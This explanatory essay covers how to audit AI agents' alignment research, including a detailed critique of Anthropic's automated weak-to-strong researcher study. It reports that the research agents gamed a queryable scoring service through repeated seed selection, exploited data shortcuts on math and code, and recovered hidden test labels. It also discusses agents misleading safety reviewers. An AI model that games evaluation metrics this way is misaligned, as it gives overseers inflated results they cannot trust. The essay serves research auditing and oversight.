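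The study also shows why a test of an auditor needs good papers as well as bad ones. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, so this doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

### Mistakes that could survive careful review

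*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to release. It argues that the agents could convince their reviewers of a badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an honesty test in a laboratory implies about a system's behaviour in the world. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch:

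- **Training for approval.** Developers train agents on human feedback, which discourages the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
- **Correlated errors.** Agents with the same training can make the same mistake in many papers at once.
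- **Volume.** Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A very capable agent may rely on concepts that no reviewer can follow.

Correlated errors matter because reviewers tend to trust a conclusion that many papers support. Suppose ten papers support a safety claim and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten instead depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

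There is some evidence that models' errors are correlated. In Song's comparison, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the 96 or so expected if the two had missed errors independently. The case for undetectable errors is more speculative, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in agents' current work are relatively easy to catch.

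One reply is that reviewers can often measure an outcome instead of judging an argument. If an agent claims that a training method makes models resist jailbreaks, someone can test the trained model on new jailbreaks, even if the agent's reasoning was strange. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Such research is still harder to evaluate than work that only has to raise a score, and conceptual research is harder still, but Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual research.

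This reply works best when the test closely matches what people care about and failure does little harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that these conditions often conflict in alignment research. Releasing a powerful system and watching what happens would be the most direct way to learn whether it is safe, but also the most dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues add that in most fields later work corrects earlier mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead to a disaster before anyone corrects it.

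They discuss two other remedies but consider neither ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but confirming this would require a way to judge performance on the harder tasks. Or developers could use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two models debate a claim. Some of the smaller judgments would still be difficult, and nobody has a good method for recombining the judgments when their errors are correlated.

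The argument has limited force for most findings of the form "method A beats method B", because an auditor can run another experiment. It has much more force when a finding helps justify a decision that people can't reverse. Those findings deserve an expert's attention whether or not a cheaper auditor has flagged them.

### Testing the auditor

An auditor, like an agent, can be tested on cases with known answers. The person running the test plants faults in copies of real findings and mixes the altered copies with unaltered ones, without telling the auditor which is which. If the auditor catches 80 of 100 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87% (95% interval). The planted faults should include omissions, since every system in Litvak's test missed some.

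The unaltered copies give an accurate false-alarm rate only if they are sound. Dong read the flags on supposedly clean items and found that some pointed to real defects, which Dong had accidentally introduced while building the test. Someone should therefore read each apparent false alarm before counting it against the auditor.

A more basic limitation of planted faults is that somebody had to think of them, so they can't show how often the auditor misses the unfamiliar mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. To catch those mistakes, experts have to examine findings that the auditor has passed.

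### Dividing the work on 1,000 findings

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 findings from its agents, 100 of them faulty. A language model screens them all, and experts then deeply audit some of them by re-running the code and reading the full record. For simplicity, the example assumes that a deep audit is always right. The table shows what the experts would receive at Luo and colleagues' two overall rates and at a better, hypothetical pair of rates.

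| Screening | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Findings flagged | Faulty share of flagged | Faulty share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 443 | 11% | 10% |
| With logs and code | 78% | 30% | 348 | 22% | 3% |
| Assumed better auditor | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% | 2% |

Screening from the paper alone is almost useless, because a flagged finding is hardly more likely to be faulty than any other. The last two rows have nearly the same detection rate, but the one with the lower false-alarm rate gives the experts half as much work.

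With the better auditor, the experts might audit all 170 flagged findings and a random 100 of the other 830. They would find 80 faulty findings among the flagged ones and about two more in the random sample. If they instead chose all 270 at random, they would find only about 27 faulty findings.

The 100 random audits are the experts' only direct evidence about what the screening missed, so they are worth doing even though they find only two faulty findings, while 100 audits of flagged findings would find 47. With two faulty findings in 100, the best estimate is that 17 of the 830 unflagged findings are faulty, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 58. The language model therefore probably detects between 58% and 98% of these agents' real faults, which is consistent with the assumed 80%.

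Now suppose the agents make unfamiliar mistakes and the language model detects only 40% of the faulty findings. It flags 130 findings, and the experts confirm that 40 of them are faulty. If the experts still believe that the model detects 80%, they will conclude that there were 50 faulty findings and that 10 remain, when there were actually 100 and 60 remain.

If the experts audited a random 100 of the 870 unflagged findings, they would find about seven faulty ones. From that, they would estimate that 61 of the 870 were faulty, with an interval of 25 to 121, and that the model's detection rate was between 25% and 62%. They would know that the screening was failing, and they could see from the seven cases what kinds of mistake it was missing.

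Experts also make mistakes, so a second expert should repeat some of the deep audits without seeing the first verdict. The experts who do the random audits may be less careful with findings they know the language model has passed. Mixing flagged and unflagged findings in one pile keeps the experts from knowing which are which.

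## A full audit of one study: Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that nine AI research agents had beaten two human researchers on a problem in AI alignment. The agents scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the humans scored 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment and how the agents gamed it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They also released the code and data, so an outside auditor has more to work with than usual.

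### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Developers train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. This stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying the problem with a small model in place of the person:

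1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for what the student could do with a perfect teacher.

The student can outperform its teacher because a large model may already know how to do the task and only need the labels to show it which task to do. But it can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

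performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 75%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

When Burns and colleagues had a model at the level of GPT-2 teach GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

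The ratio magnifies small differences when the gap is narrow. In one mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher scored 11.4%, the ceiling model 19.6% and an ordinary student 16.8%, which gives a ratio of 5.4 ÷ 8.2 = 0.66. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added 0.12 to the ratio. A student trained with a better method scored 21.8%, a ratio of 1.27. The ceiling is therefore only the result of one way of training on correct labels, and a good method can exceed it.

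### Nine agents, 800 hours

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the open-weight Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Some test examples came from the same collections as the training data, and some came from other collections.

Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent predictions to a scoring service that returned the fraction of the gap recovered. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap.

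The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage, or $22 per agent-hour. That figure leaves out the substantial time staff spent building the tasks and making them hard to game.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then continued on all the examples at a lower learning rate. It scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of examples, combined this with the student's predictions to correct the labels, and retrained the student twice.

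A reader who accepts the headline, that agents beat human researchers at this alignment problem, is likely to accept four claims:

- The agents' best method recovers far more of the gap than the best method the two researchers tuned.
- The agents' ideas about learning from a weak teacher produced the gain.
- A higher score means progress towards people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.
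- The methods work on other tasks and models.

### A test set that the agents could query

The first claim concerns statistical-conclusion validity. The agents never saw the correct labels for the chat test, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked. They used those scores to decide what to try next, which Wen and colleagues say made the test set a validation set.

In the most extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different seeds, kept the copy with the best score, used that copy to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

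A rough calculation shows how much seed picking could inflate a score. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling model 80%, as in the example above, so that 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 to 79.4%. If copies of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 150 will beat the average by about 2.65 points, by the best-of-*n* calculation used earlier. That adds 0.13 to the gap recovered, so a method that typically scores 0.84 could appear to score 0.97. But the agents' lead over the human baseline would be nearly 15 points in this example, far too much for one round of seed picking to explain.

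Repeated rounds are harder to dismiss because each one lets information from the correct labels into the training. Burns and colleagues measured a milder form of this by stopping training when the student did best on the correct labels. This raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks. They wrote that such a rule "does not constitute a valid method", because nobody would have the correct labels in the situation they were imitating.

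Using correct labels to choose between methods is more defensible than using them to choose between seeds, because other people can apply the chosen method where they have no such labels, while a lucky seed is only useful for the one model it produced. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose between methods many times, but they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods.

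Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only if the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. The better remedy is a second test set that the agents can't query at all.

Other evidence also indicates that the agents beat the baseline. A second team of nine agents, which started without assigned directions, reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best method also beat the tuned baselines on two tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. An auditor can accept that the agents' method did much better than the baseline while treating 0.97 as the top score of a search.

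A comparison of two teams is too little evidence for Wen and colleagues' further conclusion that assigning agents different directions makes them more effective. Agents within a team copied one another's findings, so each team counts as only one observation. In the August follow-up on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how well they scored.

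### Other sources of the gain

The second claim concerns internal validity. A student could score well without learning anything from its teacher if the answers could be found some other way. On two other tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code, the agents found patterns in the data that predicted the correct labels, or worked out the labels using neither the teacher nor the student's own knowledge. The researchers had tried to prevent this, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty.

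They responded by moving the agents' search to the chat task, which was harder to game, and keeping mathematics and code for later tests. The known shortcuts therefore don't explain the 0.97. The chat data may still contain a shortcut that nobody has noticed, since the researchers had predicted none of the tricks the agents used, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

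Agents also recovered some correct test labels through the scoring service. Wen and colleagues do not say which task this happened on, so an auditor can't assume that the chat result is unaffected. The direct effect may be small. Their description mentions five test examples, and on a test of 1,000, knowing five labels would add at most half a point of accuracy, or 0.025 of a 20-point gap, though an agent that recovered labels repeatedly would gain more.

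Anthropic writes that the team "detected and disqualified these entries" after giving two examples of shortcuts on mathematics and code. The summary doesn't mention seed picking or recovered labels. An auditor would want a list of the disqualified entries, the reason for each disqualification, and confirmation that someone checked the winning entry for all three problems. This evidence may well exist, because the team stored the important logs outside the agents' workspaces.

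Even an honest entry may owe part of its score to something other than its main idea. The agents' 0.93 method is an example:

1. It looks inside the student for a pattern of activity that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels.
2. It gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern and the teacher agree.
3. After a first round of training, it adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two replies change places.
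4. It trains 16 copies in this way and combines their answers.

Combining 16 copies of a model often improves accuracy, whatever labels they were trained on. If the ceiling model was a single copy, the method had an advantage unrelated to weak supervision. In a similar case, Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training step as the student, and an auditor should ask for equal treatment here. The agents usually removed components one at a time to see which mattered, but if they used the same scoring service to judge those trials, its faults would affect those results too.

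The comparison with people is unequal too. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents received the code for those methods and were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. They also co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the result when they set the human baseline. The experiment shows that agents with a lot of time and feedback can improve on tuned versions of published methods. Nobody has tested how well two people would do with the same budget and the freedom to invent their own methods.

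### From the score to human oversight

The third claim depends on construct validity in two ways. The score has to measure learning from weak supervision, and weak supervision by a small model has to be a valid stand-in for supervision by people.

The performance gap recovered depends only on the student's final accuracy, so a student could score 1 using its own knowledge and none of its teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues allowed this on purpose because they were interested in any way of eliciting the strong model's knowledge. The first step of the 0.93 method finds a pattern that divides replies into two groups, and the method then uses the teacher's labels to decide which group is better. The teacher also affects which examples get more weight, but much of the information comes from the student.

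This is close to what Burns and colleagues intended, because they wanted the teacher to bring out the student's existing abilities rather than add new ones. Still, finding that the student learned from a weak teacher is different from finding that it could already do the task. The auditor can distinguish the two by shuffling the teacher's labels and running the method again. If it still scores 0.9, the teacher contributed almost nothing.

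The step from a small model to a human supervisor is longer. Burns and colleagues name two differences, and both make the experiment easier than the real problem:

- **Copying the supervisor.** A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will be good at predicting what people would say. It may learn to reproduce human mistakes more easily than today's students reproduce a small model's mistakes.
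- **Knowledge from people.** Today's students have already seen people do these tasks, or similar ones, in their training text. A model with abilities beyond any person's will not have seen examples of them, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out.

A third difference is the scoring service, which needs correct labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated weak-to-strong experiments on open models, points out that even if a model happens to generalise as its supervisors hoped, somebody has to confirm it using a more reliable signal than ordinary human judgment. The scoring service gave the agents such a signal throughout.

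Bowkis and colleagues cite this study as an example of agents optimizing against alignment metrics. They think people tend to misjudge some things, including what a good score on such a metric implies about a real system.

Burns and colleagues reply that the alternative was theory and toy problems, and that an imperfect experiment lets researchers make progress now and improve the analogy as they go. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it does not make the score a measure of human oversight. Anthropic's plans depend on the connection between the two. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate research that is hard to check. In the same summary, the company says its results are "certainly not a sign" that models are now general-purpose alignment scientists.

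### Mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers tested the fourth claim, about external validity, themselves. They took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which chat replies were more helpful.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
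| Chat preferences, where the agents searched | Best method | 0.97 of the gap |
| Mathematics | Best method | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | Second method | 0.75 |
| Code | Best method | 0.47 |
| Code | Second method | Made the student worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chat helpfulness | The label-correcting method that scored 0.78 on chat | 0.5 points better, within noise |

The mathematics result is strong evidence that the best method doesn't depend on a quirk of the chat data. On code, that method recovered half as much as on mathematics, but still twice as much as the best human-tuned baseline. The second method probably failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there than on mathematics.

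Two details weaken these results a little. The researchers kept each method's components fixed but allowed retuning of its settings for each new task. If they tuned against the correct labels, the scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are also somewhat too high. Both tests used small models, and Wen and colleagues expect some ideas that work on small models to fail on large ones, and vice versa.

The 0.5-point gain on Sonnet 4 is on a different scale from the other results, so it does not mean that half of the gap was closed. It is also not evidence that the method has no effect. If the margin of error were two points, for example, the true effect could be anywhere from a 1.5-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

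Accounts of this test differ on which method it used. Anthropic says the team tried the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. But Wen and colleagues say the team tested the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78 on chat, well below the winner. Their account is more detailed, so an auditor should follow it and conclude that nobody has reported a production test of the 0.97 method. The error in the other two accounts makes the study look worse than it was.

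Wen and colleagues also explain why the transfer failed. The method corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the strong model's preferences, but on the production data those preferences were too faint to correct much. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they made the model choose between A and B in a single word without letting it reason first. This explanation is plausible and testable. If a better way of asking gives clearer preferences, the method should start to help.

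They add the more general reason that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they are given. Testing on harder questions or questions from a different source may not expose this, because in their own tests on mathematics and code, methods that used patterns in the data also did well on such questions. They therefore advise giving agents several datasets to work on and testing the results on entirely new ones. EleutherAI's findings also support this advice. Using the same half-billion-parameter teacher on 21 language datasets, it found that results varied strongly between datasets and that no modification of the basic method consistently helped.

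### The written verdict

A verdict should mark each claim as supported, narrowed, or unsupported, state the wording that the evidence supports, and list what evidence is missing. A claim is supported if it can stand as written, and narrowed if only a smaller claim can. It is unsupported if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, so an unsupported claim may still be true.

| Claim | Verdict | What the evidence supports | Missing evidence |
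|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method recovers far more of the gap than the researchers' best | Supported | The difference is large, but 0.97 is the highest score from a search with unlimited feedback | The number of submissions, the spread between seeds, and a score on chat data the agents could not query |
| The agents' ideas about learning from a weak teacher produced the gain | Narrowed | The best method contains something that also works on mathematics and code; how much comes from the teacher's labels is unknown | Checks of the winning entry for gaming, a ceiling model with the same advantages, and a run with shuffled teacher labels |
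| A higher score means progress towards people supervising more capable AI | Unsupported | A higher score means that a student came closer to a model trained on correct labels | Tests with human supervisors, and on tasks where the student's knowledge did not come from people |
| The methods work on other tasks and models | Narrowed | One method worked well on mathematics and moderately on code, with small models | A production test of the best method, with a margin of error, and tests on more model pairs |

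Anthropic itself reported most of the evidence against the headline, including the gaming and the failed production test. It also tested the methods on new tasks when it could have stopped at 0.97. An auditor should give credit for this candor and should not assume that a less candid paper is more sound. The August follow-up corrected some of the faults by using a hidden benchmark and methods written down in advance.

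The most important further test would be a single scored trial of the 0.97 method on new data and larger models. The researchers would first fix the method, its settings and the number of seeds. If the new data required different settings, they would tune them using only the weak teacher's labels, the only labels available in real use. Someone outside the team would hold the correct labels and score everything once, including the human-tuned baselines, a ceiling model that also combines several copies, and a version of the method with shuffled teacher labels.

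If the method recovered about 0.9 of the gap and the shuffled version almost none, the second claim could stand as written and the fourth would be much stronger. A result around 0.5 would suggest a useful method with an inflated headline score. If the method did no better than the human-tuned baselines, the agents had probably found something specific to their original models and data. If the shuffled version did as well as the real one, the agents would have found a good way to draw out a model's existing knowledge, but would not have shown that the model can learn from a weak teacher.
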